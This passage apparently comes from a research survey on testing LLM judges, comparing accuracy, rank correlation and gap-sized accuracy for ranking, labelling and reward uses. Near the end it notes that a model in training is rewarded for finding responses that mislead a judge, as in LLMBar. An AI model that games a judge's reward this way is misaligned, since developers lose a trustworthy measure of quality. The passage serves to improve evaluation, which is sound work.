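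Dorner and colleagues give another argument against relying on accuracy. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of responses, its mistakes may all favour a system or all count against it, so the system's average score can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. Without knowing more, one could trust the order of two systems only if they were more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the order of two systems that differ by 2 points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. Real judges are seldom that one-sided, but one can't rule it out from accuracy alone.

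The argument for testing a judge on single verdicts comes from uses that don't involve ranking systems. Skywork Gemma's labels weren't useful despite its ρ of 0.95, and Landesberg's judges had to choose between answers to one prompt. Landesberg accepts that aggregate measures can be right for a leaderboard, and Brocai and Becker write about recovering a ranking, so much of the dispute goes away once each side states the use it has in mind.

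How to test a judge used for training is harder to settle. A model learns from thousands of labels, so random mistakes average out, as they do in a ranking. That favours Brocai and Becker's view that some mistakes matter far more than others. But the labels compare responses from one system, so a ranking of systems doesn't test the judge on the relevant pairs. A developer needs to know which kinds of response the judge's mistakes on those pairs favour, and neither ρ nor plain accuracy measures that.

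Measuring a judge's accuracy by the size of the quality gap comes closer to testing it for these other uses. When GPT-5 compared two answers in Landesberg's test, it was right on 66% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94% of those with a large one. Its accuracy on the large differences may matter more. If the small gap is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 34% error rate lowers quality by an average of 0.007 per choice. If the large gap is 0.3, a 6% error rate lowers it by 0.018. A test for choosing answers or labelling data should use pairs of answers from one system to the same prompt. Brocai and Becker recommend that people rank whole sets of items instead of judging isolated pairs, so that the size of each gap is known. A ranked set of answers to one prompt would suit this test well.

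Controlled edits can test a judge used as a reward as well as one used to compare checkpoints, because they show how much a model could raise its score by changing only its style. Responses written to mislead a judge, such as those in LLMBar, are more useful for testing a judge used as a reward than one used for ranking, because a model in training is rewarded for finding such responses.

The most direct way to test a judge that labels data or supplies a reward is still to train a model with it and ask people to evaluate the result. This test is expensive and not very precise. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 battles per model, and each Arena score still had a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.
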